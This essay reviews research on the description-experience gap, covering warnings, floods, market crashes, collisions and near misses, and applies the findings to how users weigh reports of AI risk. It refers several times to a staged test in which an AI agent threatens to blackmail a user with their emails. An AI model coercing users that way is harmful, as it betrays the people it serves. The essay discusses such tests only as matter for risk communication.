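Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether the order of warning and safe experience matters. In Study 1, 62 people pressed one of two unmarked buttons 100 times for real money. The safe button always paid $0.10. The risky button paid $0.13, except that each press had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. On average, the risky button paid more, about $0.115 a press.

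Before the first press, an early group read a warning that gave the exact chance of losing $15 and said there was no other way to lose money. A late group read the same warning after 50 presses, with an added sentence saying the warning had been true since the beginning. The researchers excluded the four people who lost the $15 because they wanted to know how a warning affects people who never experience the loss.

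For the last 50 presses, everyone had the same warning and a run of safe experience (encounters with a risk in which nothing bad happened). The early group chose the risky button 44% of the time, and the late group chose it about 19 percentage points more often. This result is weak on its own (p < .10), because chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

The order would make no difference to an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. They start with a degree of belief in each possible level of risk and multiply it by the probability of each new piece of evidence at that level. The order of multiplication doesn't change the result, so a warning followed by 50 safe presses should leave the same belief as 50 safe presses followed by a warning. In this experiment the safe presses shouldn't have mattered at all, because the warning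 gave the exact odds. At those odds, about 95% of people (0.999^50) would get through 50 risky presses unharmed.

The difference in Study 1 could also have arisen because the early group had pressed the risky button less and so had seen fewer of its 13-cent payments. In Study 2, 67 people saw after every press what each button would have paid, so the two groups had identical evidence. The difference grew, and in the second half the early group took the risk 53% of the time and the late group 80%.

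Excluding participants who experienced the loss could also have distorted the comparison, because it removes some of the boldest people, and more of them from the bolder group. Study 3 therefore delayed any loss until the end of the session, so none of its 46 participants saw one while choosing. The figures were 46% for the early group and 71% for the late group.

Part of the difference was habit. People tended to repeat their last few choices, and the late group in Study 1 had pressed the risky button 84% of the time in the first half. Pooling the three studies, Barron and colleagues estimate that these old habits accounted for about 80% of the difference on the first press after the late warning, but only 10% to 30% over the whole second half. The rest came from a lasting difference in willingness to take the risk, which the researchers attribute to people giving more weight to a warning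 that arrives first. This difference started at only about 7 points but grew as people kept repeating their recent choices.

In Study 4, 60 people only watched for the first 50 of 100 rounds. They pressed a third button that showed what the other two would have paid, with no money at stake, and then chose between those two in the remaining rounds. This time the timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even people warned early took the risk 77% of the time. An early warning had helped people who had to act on it immediately, but it didn't help people who first watched 50 harmless outcomes.

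Study 5 gave people a full description of both buttons but no experience with them. Of those who had to pick one button for 100 plays, 28% picked the risky one. Others could divide the 100 plays between the buttons, and they gave the risky one 24%. This suggests that the early warning in the first three studies moved people toward what they would have chosen from a description alone. The results also show that small, regular gains can be persuasive, since even the early groups, who knew about the $15 loss, took the risk far more often than people who had only read about the extra 3 cents.

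Study 4 in particular should worry people who publish staged scenarios. Someone who reads about the blackmail test when they have no agent and nothing to decide is much like the study's early group. By the time they consider giving an agent access to their email, other people's uneventful use may have undone the advantage of having read the story early. A warning on the screen where users grant access would more closely resemble the conditions in the first three studies. Barron and colleagues cite some support for tying warnings to decisions. An interactive DVD that made teenage girls choose what they would do in filmed scenes reduced risky sexual behavior more than a book with the same information.

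### Drugs, downloads and later experiments

Barron and colleagues also collected cases from outside the laboratory. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration put its strongest warning on cisapride, a stomach drug with about 5 million users, after reports of 61 incidents and four deaths. Use among first-time patients then fell by 17%, while use among repeat patients rose by 2%. When the record industry sued 261 people for sharing music files in 2003, downloading fell by 14%, but the average number of files per user rose from 59 to 63, which would happen if mostly light users had stopped. Car owners are also less likely to respond to a safety recall if they have had the car for more than two years.

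The researchers acknowledge that none of this proves safe experience was the cause. Heavy downloaders may just care more about music. The cisapride patients had more reason to rely on their own experience than the button-pressers did, because people differ in how susceptible they are to a side effect. Someone who has taken a drug for a year without harm has learned something about their own body that isn't on the label.

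Later experiments mostly agree that warnings work better when they come early. The preprint *Better early than never* reports three experiments with 1,037 participants, who used both description and experience when they had both. Descriptions influenced them more when they came first, and seeing the rare event while sampling made no difference to people who had already read the description. *Timing of descriptions shapes experience-based risky choice* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey, 2020) likewise found that a description had more effect on people with little experience of the task. But the pattern reversed when participants could also see what the other option would have paid. That is hard to reconcile with Barron and colleagues' Study 2, where people could see this too and the early warning still worked better. The advantage of an early warning is therefore fairly well supported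 for people who see only the results of their own choices, as users of AI agents usually do, but uncertain for people who also see the results of the option they didn't choose.

### Can the odds simply stay in view?

Warnings may lose force even if the odds stay on the screen. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), Erev, Ert and colleagues gave people a full description of their options and feedback on their choices. In one problem, participants could lose 1 for certain or take a 5% chance of losing 20, which is equally bad on average. In the last five of 25 choices, they took the gamble 64% of the time. When the same amounts were gains, they took it only 29% of the time. In both versions, people chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome, although they could read its probability. Erev and colleagues examined 14 well-known patterns of choice in this way, and Hertwig and Wulff note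 that a few rounds of feedback eliminated or reversed most of those that come from studies of described gambles.

Erev and colleagues' explanation is that people try to avoid immediate regret, and that feedback makes them try harder. The gamble turns out better than the sure loss 95% of the time, so someone who takes the sure loss nearly always finds out that it was unnecessary. Checking each email before an agent sends it feels much the same, because each check takes a minute and almost always proves unnecessary, whatever the user has read about the risk.

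More information may even lead people to take more risk. In an article republished by UNSW (2015), an Australian university, Ben Newell described a computer game he built with three colleagues, in which players chose where to live among three villages for 400 rounds. One village was safe but paid little. In the second, a disaster struck in 10 rounds out of 100 and hit a few houses. In the third, a disaster struck in 1 round out of 100 and hit nearly every house, so any one house was equally at risk in either village. All players knew these odds. One group learned only about disasters that hit their own house, another about disasters anywhere in their village, and a third about disasters in either risky village. The third group had the most information and took the most risk. Newell thinks a full report of every round mainly reminded people that nothing bad usually happens.

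This finding has not held up well. Newell and colleagues later repeated the comparison between the second and third kinds of feedback in a preregistered study with 242 participants. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports that the expected rise in risk-taking did not appear. The replication deserves more weight because the two original data sets had 60 participants each. Liang and colleagues also note that experiments disagree about descriptions in general. Some find that adding a description to experience makes people more careful, while others find that repeated summaries make them neglect rare events even more. This evidence is too mixed to conclude that regular incident reports from AI companies make users complacent, but reports that mostly list months without incidents probably don't warn them much.

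### How much a clean record is worth

The button-pressers should have ignored their safe record because they knew the exact odds. Nobody knows the exact odds that an AI agent will misbehave, so a user's own record does count for something. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives one simple answer. If an event has happened s times in n independent trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at

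(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every possible rate as equally likely before the first trial. In effect, it adds one imaginary trial in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. After n trials without a failure, the chance of a failure next time is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as the record grows but never reaches zero.

Hertwig and Wulff apply the rule to the nearly 800,000 people who live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in March 1944. Someone who has lived there for 20 years can be more than 99.9% sure that there will be no eruption tomorrow. Under the same starting assumption, the chance that n days without an eruption will be followed by another m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is only about 50% for another 20 years. It is reasonable for the resident to feel safe from day to day, but someone deciding whether to move needs to consider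 the risk over the next 20 years.

Now take an invented AI example. Suppose that a chatbot misbehaves seriously in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, at random.

| Conversations so far | Users who have never seen a failure | Laplace's estimate for the next conversation, after none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 in 102 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,002 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 10,002 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 30,002 |

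About 90% of people who have had 1,000 conversations have never seen a failure. If they have nothing else to go on, they should by Laplace's rule estimate the chance of a failure in the next conversation at about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Their record falls well short of justifying an estimate of zero. Among a million people with 1,000 conversations each, roughly 95,000 will have seen at least one failure, and the other 905,000 may not understand their complaints.

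A clean record is also very weak evidence against a warning about something this rare. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations and that it never fails. A thousand clean conversations are certain if the chatbot never fails and 90% likely if the warning is true, so they should lower the user's confidence in the warning only from 50% to about 47.5%. The same record would be overwhelming evidence against a claim that the chatbot fails once in 100 conversations, because the chance of 1,000 clean conversations at that rate is about 1 in 23,000.

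A regular user who reads about the blackmail test is therefore right to conclude that such behavior is far less common in ordinary use than in the test, but not that it never happens. The user's experience is also limited to certain kinds of use. A thousand conversations about recipes and cover letters are little evidence of how an agent with access to a company's email would behave.

### Do regular users of AI worry less?

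From these findings, we can predict that regular users of AI whose experience has been safe will discount a report of misbehavior more than newcomers do, and more than their safe experience justifies. This prediction is about how people respond to a report, so a regular user might be quite worried about AI in general and still give little weight to the blackmail test.

Some journalism seems to contradict the idea that using AI more simply makes people less concerned about it. In September 2026, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column said that most people find AI only modestly useful, as a cleverer search engine, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively fear that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. The column contrasts a manager who uses AI for emails and presentations with an Anthropic data scientist who watches it improve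 all day and spends evenings discussing it with others who do the same.

The column is a sketch by journalists, without survey figures, and the two people differ in much more than hours of use. As Axios points out, employees of AI companies work with models the public hasn't seen. They are also more likely to know of failures, so their experience can hardly be called safe. Even at the invented rate of 1 in 10,000, a person with 20,000 conversations has an 86% chance of having seen a serious failure. People also learn about more than safety from using AI. Someone who sees an agent finish a week's work in an afternoon may come to trust it more with email and also worry more about what later agents could do. The manager fits the prediction better, but may be unconcerned because AI seems unimpressive rather than because it has behaved well.

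Surveys that compare users with non-users are also hard to interpret because people choose whether to use AI. People who distrust AI tend to avoid it, so users would probably be less worried than non-users even if using it had no effect on their views. People also choose to join AI companies, and some join because they already think the technology is dangerous. The same problem affects a study that Barron and colleagues discuss, in which people who had drunk alcohol gave lower estimates of the risk of a car accident than people who never had. The drinkers may have learned from safe evenings that the risk was small, or they may have started drinking because they already thought so.

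An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give the same AI agent to people who have never used one, and randomly assign them to read about the blackmail test either before the first day or after a month. If safe experience weakens the warning, the people who read about the test after a month should then let the agent keep more access to their email than those who read about it at the start.

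## Do people who have lived through a harm take it more seriously?

People can take a warning less seriously when they haven't experienced the harm, but the popular claim about AI concerns people who have. Most studies of people who have lived through a flood, a market crash or a car collision find that they become more careful, though the change is often smaller than one might expect and tends to fade.

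### Floods and insurance

Flood insurance is a good measure of how seriously people take a risk, because it costs money and American homeowners decide every year whether to buy it. Their ordinary home insurance excludes floods. The federal government sets the price of the separate flood policy and doesn't raise it for a house that has flooded, so if sales rise after a flood, it is probably because more people want coverage.

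Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked the number of flood insurance policies per person in American communities before and after large regional floods between 1990 and 2007. In communities damaged by a flood, the number rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable. When another flood hit the same community, the same rise and decline followed.

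A 9% rise is modest. In a town of 10,000 households where 1,000 have a policy, 90 more would buy one and 8,910 would still have none. But many homes in a damaged town don't flood, so people whose homes did may have reacted much more strongly than the average.

Gallagher also looked at people who had only heard about a flood. Each American county belongs to a television market with its own local news, and stations in a market with a flood ran about three times as many stories about flooding. In places that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area, the number of flood insurance policies rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities, and the effect lasted six years. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference.

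This is an unusually direct comparison of lived and reported harm, since the danger, the insurance and the price were the same. Reports had an effect, but a smaller one than lived experience. The true difference is probably larger than three to one, because many households in the flooded communities stayed dry and had also seen the flood on television.

People didn't seem to consider how relevant a flood was to their own risk. Viewers reacted as strongly to floods in places with a very different flood history as to floods in places much like their own. In the flooded communities, floods that caused low-cost damage raised sales as much as those that caused high-cost damage. *Understanding the long-term impact of flooding on the wellbeing of residents* reports a similar result for worry. Residents whose gardens had flooded in 2007 were as concerned about future floods as those whose homes had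 flooded, with average scores of 3.44 and 3.40. People who had escaped the flooding averaged 2.63.

### Forgetting, or moving away

Most American communities have decades of flood records. One more flood should hardly change a risk estimate based on all those years, but it might greatly change one based only on recent years, as Laplace's rule shows. Suppose a resident knows that there were floods in 5 of the last 50 years. The rule puts the chance of a flood next year at 6/52, or 11.5%. If the count rises to 6 in 50, the estimate becomes 7/52, or 13.5%. A neighbor considers only the last five years, which were dry. After a flood, the neighbor's estimate doubles from 1/7 to 2/7, stays there while the flood is among the last five years, and then falls back to 1/7.

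Gallagher's simulations also support this. A model in which homeowners used the full 50-year record could not reproduce the sharp rise and quick decline in flood insurance sales, while models that gave recent floods more weight could.

A homeowner who seems to have forgotten a flood may have moved to town after it. After a flood, the number of insurance policies fell quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers contributed to the decline. But when Gallagher compared counties by how many people moved in each year, the difference was not statistically significant. The data don't show which homeowners dropped their policies, so it's unclear how much of the decline came from people changing their minds.

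### Crashes, lived through and on a graph

The effects of a bad stock market seem to last longer. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) used American surveys from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through years of low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. Those who did own stocks invested a smaller share of their savings in them. Recent returns had more influence than distant ones, especially on young people.

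Generations differ in more than the returns they have lived through, and someone who grew up in the Depression may also be cautious because of unemployment or war. But people who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds, which counts against this explanation, because general caution about money should not depend so closely on which investment had done badly. "Experience" is used loosely here to mean how the market did during a person's lifetime, whether or not they had money in it, so some of these people knew of the losses only from the news.

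*Description and experience* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2016) reports an experiment that separated the effects of description and experience. The researchers gave 200 people an imaginary €100 to divide each month between cash, which earned 0.25% a month, and a fund that followed the real Spanish stock index from July 1999 to September 2013. Participants didn't know which market it was, and their pay depended on how well they did.

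The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group invested from the start and went through a long crash in which stocks lost 57%. Another began in month 40, after the crash. The other two began in month 100, after seeing a graph of past prices, which included the crash for one group and started after it for the other. The researchers compared how much everyone held in stocks from month 100 on. A second experiment, with new participants, inverted the price changes, so the crash became a boom. A third repeated the first but matched the groups' starting wealth, since going through a crash also leaves people with less money.

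| Share held in stocks | Invested through the event | Began investing after it | Saw it on a graph | Saw a graph that began after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 22.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| Boom | 24.8% | 16.2% | 29.3% | 27.3% |
| Crash, with wealth matched | 22.4% | 27.5% | 30.5% | 30.0% |

Seeing the crash on a graph made almost no difference, which roughly fits the claim that descriptions of a disaster don't move people. But the effect of investing through the crash was also small, and it may have been zero, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 11 points less in stocks to 1.7 points more. The third experiment adds less support than it seems to, because its 22.4% comes from the same 50 people as in the first. Investing through the boom had a clearer effect, of 8.7 points.

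People who had learned about the market by investing also held less in stocks than people who had learned from a graph, even after a boom. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that investors who go through a market month by month feel every small loss, while people who see a graph do not. If so, experience can make people cautious even without a disaster. The button-pressing experiments would lead one to expect the opposite, but losses in this experiment were not rare, because stocks lose money in many months.

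### Collisions and caution

In *Do Young Drivers Become Safer After Being Involved in a Collision?*, O'Brien and colleagues (2017) put cameras and accelerometers in the cars of 254 drivers aged 16 and 17 and counted hard braking, fast starts and sharp turns per 1,000 miles. Among the 41 drivers who had a severe collision, the rate of these maneuvers fell by about 34% right afterwards, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teens Drive More Safely in the Months After a Crash*. The rate began to rise again after about two months but stayed below its level before the collision.

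Some of the fall may not be due to learning. Collisions are more likely during a spell of reckless driving, which would probably have ended anyway. Young drivers also become steadily safer with practice, whether or not they crash. But neither explains why the rate rose again in the third month. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that the collision lost its influence as the drivers completed more safe trips. They also cite evidence that injured drivers can remain distressed for up to three years, so worry may long outlast the change in behavior.

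### What people who stayed dry don't imagine

Siegrist and Gutscher (2008), in *Natural Hazards and Motivation for Mitigation Behavior*, proposed that living through a flood affects people more than hearing about one because people who have never been in a flood underestimate how bad it feels. They interviewed 201 people in Switzerland after the severe floods of August 2005. Gutscher (2010) reports in *The Role of Affect in Communicating Flood Risks* that 105 of the households had suffered flood damage, typically of about $60,000. The other 96 had escaped it but lived in places that official maps rated as equally exposed, so the two groups faced a similar risk of future floods.

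The people who had not been flooded strongly underestimated the negative feelings that a flood causes. Their ratings of fear during the flood did not differ significantly from those of people who had been flooded, but the two groups differed on the uncertainty during and after the flood, the dirt in the house, and the time and effort of cleaning up. People seem to find it harder to imagine the months after a flood than the fear of rising water.

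For AI, this suggests that a vivid account of an agent threatening to forward someone's emails may convey the fear well enough but leave out much of what a real victim would go through, such as weeks of not knowing who had read them. Each person was interviewed only once, 9 to 12 months after the flood, so the interviews can't show that foreseeing these feelings would have made anyone prepare.

### The hot-stove effect

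A bad experience can also change behavior permanently, because a person who avoids whatever caused it stops learning about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a stove lid, even a cold one. They offered it as another explanation for caution that people usually attribute to temperament or culture.

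The effect arises because people keep doing what has gone well and stop doing what has gone badly. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that someone who overrates an option will keep choosing it and find out the truth, while someone who underrates it will avoid it and never find out. The effect arises even if people don't avoid the option completely, but only try it less often once they think it is worse.

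Suppose an AI agent saves its user one hour on 90% of jobs and loses them five hours on the other 10%. It saves 0.4 hours a job on average, so it is worth using. If users give up on it as soon as their own average is negative, anyone who has a failure in the first five jobs will quit, since even four successes and one failure add up to a loss of an hour. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, so at least four in ten users will abandon a useful agent and never learn that they were unlucky. If the agent failed on 30% of jobs instead, users would lose 0.8 hours a job on average. About a third of them (0.7^3) would have no failures in the first three jobs and think highly of the agent, but they would keep using it and soon discover that it loses them time overall.

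The effect depends on whether people can avoid the risk. A teenager who needs the car to get to school keeps driving, and every safe trip is new evidence about the risk. A homeowner who doesn't move experiences one flood-free year after another. An investor who has sold everything no longer earns returns and can only read about them. This may partly explain why young drivers' caution started to wear off after two months, while flooded communities stayed cautious for years and investors can stay cautious for decades. But the harms also differed in size, and a driver can make more safe trips in two months than a homeowner can have flood-free years in a lifetime.

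### When the witnesses die

Even when people remember a disaster all their lives, their grandchildren won't have that memory. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in what is now the Czech Republic, measuring each one's height above the nearest river or stream. Seven extreme floods struck the Vltava region during those centuries.

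In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new villages on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years, they founded them at about the old height again, and this did not change in the third and fourth generations. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. By the time the witnesses tell their story, they may have forgotten much of it, their words no longer convey the fear, and the young may find the story ridiculous.

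The study is about where people founded new villages, so it doesn't show that anyone moved back to the river, although it is sometimes summarized that way. Other results fit the conclusion less well. After the floods, people also founded new villages farther uphill in a comparison area outside the Vltava region, and the shift was larger there than in the Vltava region. Either news of the floods spread well, in which case witnesses were less important than the researchers think, or something else led people to settle farther uphill. The share of new villages inside the flood zones was also not significantly lower after floods than before.

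The researchers point out that the founders may have remembered the floods. A village needs water every day, while an extreme flood comes once in several generations. Safe sites also ran short as the population grew. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, about 10% to 15% of new settlements were in flood zones, even after major floods. Building by the river is therefore weak evidence that the founders had forgotten the floods.

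### Experience that leaves people unprepared

Much research finds that living through a harm does not lead people to take precautions. In *The Risk Perception Paradox* (2013), Wachinger, Renn and colleagues reviewed studies of natural hazards and found that personal experience and trust in the authorities had the most influence on how people saw a risk, but that people who saw a high risk often did nothing about it. Some had decided that the benefits of living in a hazardous area outweighed the risk. Others thought that protection was the government's job, or lacked the money or other means to protect themselves.

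According to the summary in *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, most surveys find that people who have experienced a flood are more likely to take precautions, but surveys in the Czech Republic and Greece found no such link. Even where the link exists, the experience may not be the cause. People who have been through a flood tend to live where floods are common, so they would have good reason to prepare even if their own homes had stayed dry.

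Experience can also teach people that a danger is mild. Dutch homeowners whose houses had been damaged by floods generally thought another flood was more likely than other homeowners did, but they expected it to do less damage. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* suggests this is because recent floods in the Netherlands have been small. A serious failure of the country's dikes would do far more damage than those floods did.

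Many surveys count both serious and minor floods as flood experience. *Population Preparedness for Disasters and Extreme Weather Events*, a study in Slovakia, asked people about the worst effects they had suffered. Of those who had suffered any, 48% reported major damage and 15% a threat to life or health, but 36% reported nothing worse than minor damage or practical inconvenience. If serious floods alarm people and minor ones reassure them, a survey that combines the two may find no effect.

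During a wave of terrorist attacks in Israel, people who had only heard about the danger reacted more than people who lived with it. Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005) compared how Israelis and foreign tourists responded to the attacks, which began in 2000. Foreigners largely stopped coming, while Israelis' hotel stays held up much better. The researchers attribute this difference to the description-experience gap, since tourists relied on news reports while locals had gone out day after day and come home safe.

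There are simpler explanations too. A tourist can easily go to Greece instead, and an Israeli who gave up a trip abroad might have spent the holiday in a hotel at home. Most Israelis had also lived near attacks without being in one, so their own experience was a long run of safety.

South Koreans' experience has taught them to ignore one danger and to fear another. Hertwig and Wulff quote a visitor to Seoul who woke to the news that North Korea had just fired a ballistic missile. The visitor waited for sirens but heard none, and the hotel's breakfast buffet was packed. North Korea had been testing missiles since 1984 without attacking the city. But in 2020 South Korea responded to COVID-19 faster and more forcefully than most other countries. Many observers credit its experience in 2015, when the authorities badly mishandled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus.

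### From a disaster to a policy

To support a policy, people also have to connect what happened to them with what the policy would regulate. Research on extreme weather suggests that this connection matters. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined data on natural hazards with a survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policies, but people who believed that climate change had made such weather worse were more supportive.

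The study's exposure figures describe populations rather than each respondent's own losses, so it can't rule out that people who lost a house changed their minds. Blaming a storm on climate change may also be a result of political views rather than a cause of them, since people who already favor climate policy will be readier to do so. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that disasters produce policy by themselves. A flood is at least easy to recognize, whereas a company whose AI agent has leaked its emails might blame the employee who set up the agent, the firm that sold it, or a hacker, without anyone drawing a conclusion about misalignment.

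### How strong reactions fit with underweighting

In laboratory experiments, people who learn about risks from experience choose as if they gave rare losses too little weight. Outside the laboratory, some victims of floods and crashes seem to overreact. Both can be true because most people who face the risk of a rare disaster never go through one.

If a flood has a 1% chance of striking each year, about 90% of households (0.99^10) will see no flood in ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that these households act as if the yearly chance were 0.3%, while the other 10% act as if it were 5%. The average across all households is then about 0.75%, still below the true 1%. A researcher would therefore find that the town as a whole underweights the risk, even though the flood victims overweight it.

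Elke Weber, whose earlier work on animals helped found research on the description-experience gap, wrote in a 2006 article on climate change that unlikely events cause less concern than they should on average, but more than they should on the rare occasions when they happen. Hertwig and Wulff call the time after such an event an "experiential refractory period", in which a person is alert and acts as if the risk were larger than it is. They expect this period to last longer after greater harm. People in button-pressing experiments react in a similar but weaker way, becoming briefly more careful after losing a few points.

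If an AI agent ruined a thousand people, they might never use one again. Gallagher's results suggest that the news would also make other people more careful, but less so and only temporarily.

### Harms that nobody can live through beforehand

For some dangers, people experience the harm too late to prevent it. Weber's article, subtitled *Why global warming does not scare us (yet)*, argued that people take precautions when they are worried, and that they worry about what they have recently experienced or have a gut reaction to. In 2006, few people in rich countries had noticed any serious effect of global warming. They knew about it from statistics about a distant future, which alarm hardly anyone. By the time they had experienced enough to be alarmed, much of the damage would be irreversible. Weber therefore proposed giving people a gut reaction in advance, perhaps by simulating what warming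 would do to places they cared about.

The problem is worse for a catastrophe that would kill everyone. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that people probably underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. Humanity's survival so far is also much weaker evidence of safety than a user's record of safe conversations. A user can count a bad conversation afterward, but nobody would be left to count an extinction, so people who look back on history will always find that humanity survived, whatever the risk has been.

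Yudkowsky also doubted that smaller disasters prepare people for larger ones. He argued that people treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen and protect themselves against a flood of that size, when they should infer from several small floods that a big one is possible. The Dutch homeowners' low expectations of damage fit this argument. If the same is true of AI, a string of minor incidents, such as an insulting blog post or a shop that loses money, could lead the public to think misaligned AI is only a nuisance.

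South Korea's response to COVID-19 is a counterexample, because a smaller outbreak, of MERS, does seem to have prepared people for a much larger one. Unlike a small Dutch flood, MERS had by many accounts brought the country to the brink of a pandemic. People may be more likely to take a limited harm as a sign of worse to come when they think it nearly became a disaster.

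## Does a danger that harmed no one alarm people or reassure them?

South Korea seems to have learned from an outbreak that nearly became a pandemic. But in most experiments on near misses, people become less careful afterward. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not, such as a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. A staged scenario also presents a danger that hurt nobody, so it could reassure people in the same way.

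### Counting luck as success

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley argued that people treat near misses as successes. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission, depending on the version of the story, succeeded, failed, or was saved only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. An organization that judges managers this way has little reason to investigate near misses.

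In further experiments, participants ran a simulated mission themselves. Dillon and Tinsley showed them data on failures, including estimates of wheel damage, and gave some an extra paragraph about an earlier near miss. Those who read it felt the risk was lower and were more likely to choose the riskier option.

They hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people calculate a probability by following rules, but that their feeling of risk comes from associations, which are pleasant for a mission that ended well. Similarly, Barron and Yechiam's button-pressers overestimated the chance of a loss and took the gamble anyway. A survey that measured only probability estimates could therefore show no effect from a near miss.

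### Storms that missed

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same effect in household decisions. People who had information about a past near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance than people who had no such information. This was true of both the general public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes the latter group as professional risk experts.

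Another experiment asked people whether they would evacuate before a hurricane, and varied the probability of damage. The near miss still had a strong effect. If people had used the near miss only to estimate the odds, information about the odds should have made it irrelevant.

Something similar may have happened after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. According to the summary in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, residents who suffered little damage tended to assume that later threats would be mild too, even when officials warned them of aftershocks.

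But people who escape a disaster don't always feel reassured. In Gallagher's study, households that stayed dry bought more flood insurance when they shared a television market with a flooded area. Watching the flood ruin other people's homes may have made their own escape look like luck.

### "It missed us" or "it nearly got us"

If a mudslide stops at a clump of trees just above a house, the owner could conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had grown a little farther to the left. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first interpretation resilient and the second vulnerable, and argues that almost every near miss allows both.

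*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested whether how people interpret a near miss changes what they do. The scenarios involved evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water, and the participants ranged from novices to people with expertise. When people saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the danger and took more risk. When the account drew attention to the harm that had nearly occurred, so that people saw a disaster that almost happened, this effect weakened and they took more precautions.

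Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, points out that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take more precautions than people who hear the resilient version, but only about as many as people who hear about no near miss. If so, someone who publicizes a near miss as a warning should probably expect it to make people little more careful if they interpret it as intended, and less careful if they don't.

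Sandman makes an exception for very vivid and frightening cases. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania heavily damaged the plant, but very little radiation escaped and nobody died. The nuclear industry took this as proof of how safe its plants were, while the public saw an example of nuclear technology going badly wrong. This is only one case, but it suggests that people can reject the resilient interpretation even when those who run the system promote it.

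### Who sees a warning

People also differ in which interpretation they tend toward. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures this tendency. Its developers tried 21 questions on 298 people recruited online and kept the ten that worked best. People's scores predicted how they responded to a story about a near miss, so two readers of the same account may draw opposite lessons however it is worded. The questionnaire has not yet been validated on real storms.

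Organizations can also influence how people interpret near misses. In three studies reported in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) subtly reminded business students and NASA managers and contractors that they were accountable, that the project was important, or that they should avoid risk. The reminders made them examine near misses more critically. According to *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (atesmeh, 2014), business professor Peter Madsen found in NASA's own record that the agency recognized more near misses when it stressed safety and the significance of its projects.

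### Evidence from real escapes

Sandman calls the research on near misses "unequivocal", which is too strong. Most of the experiments come from one group of researchers and use invented stories, and studies of real near misses have less consistent results.

de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, were able to study a real one. Between August 29 and September 2, 2019, while Dorian threatened Florida, interviewers telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone areas. The hurricane then turned away, and 255 of the same households answered a second survey several months later. Their average level of worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, a drop that chance alone would be unlikely to produce (p = 0.017). Their concern about the consequences, their estimates of the probability of a flood and their estimates of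 the repair costs hadn't changed significantly.

This fits Dillon and Tinsley's idea that a near miss changes feelings more than estimates, but the change is small and has a simpler explanation, which is that people worry more while a hurricane is heading toward them. Nobody asked these residents how worried they were before Dorian formed, so they may have been more worried after the near miss than before the storm. The surveys also can't show whether the near miss made anyone drop their insurance or ignore the next evacuation order.

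An older study looked at what people did. In 1996 many South Carolinians evacuated ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon recounts that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, and that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

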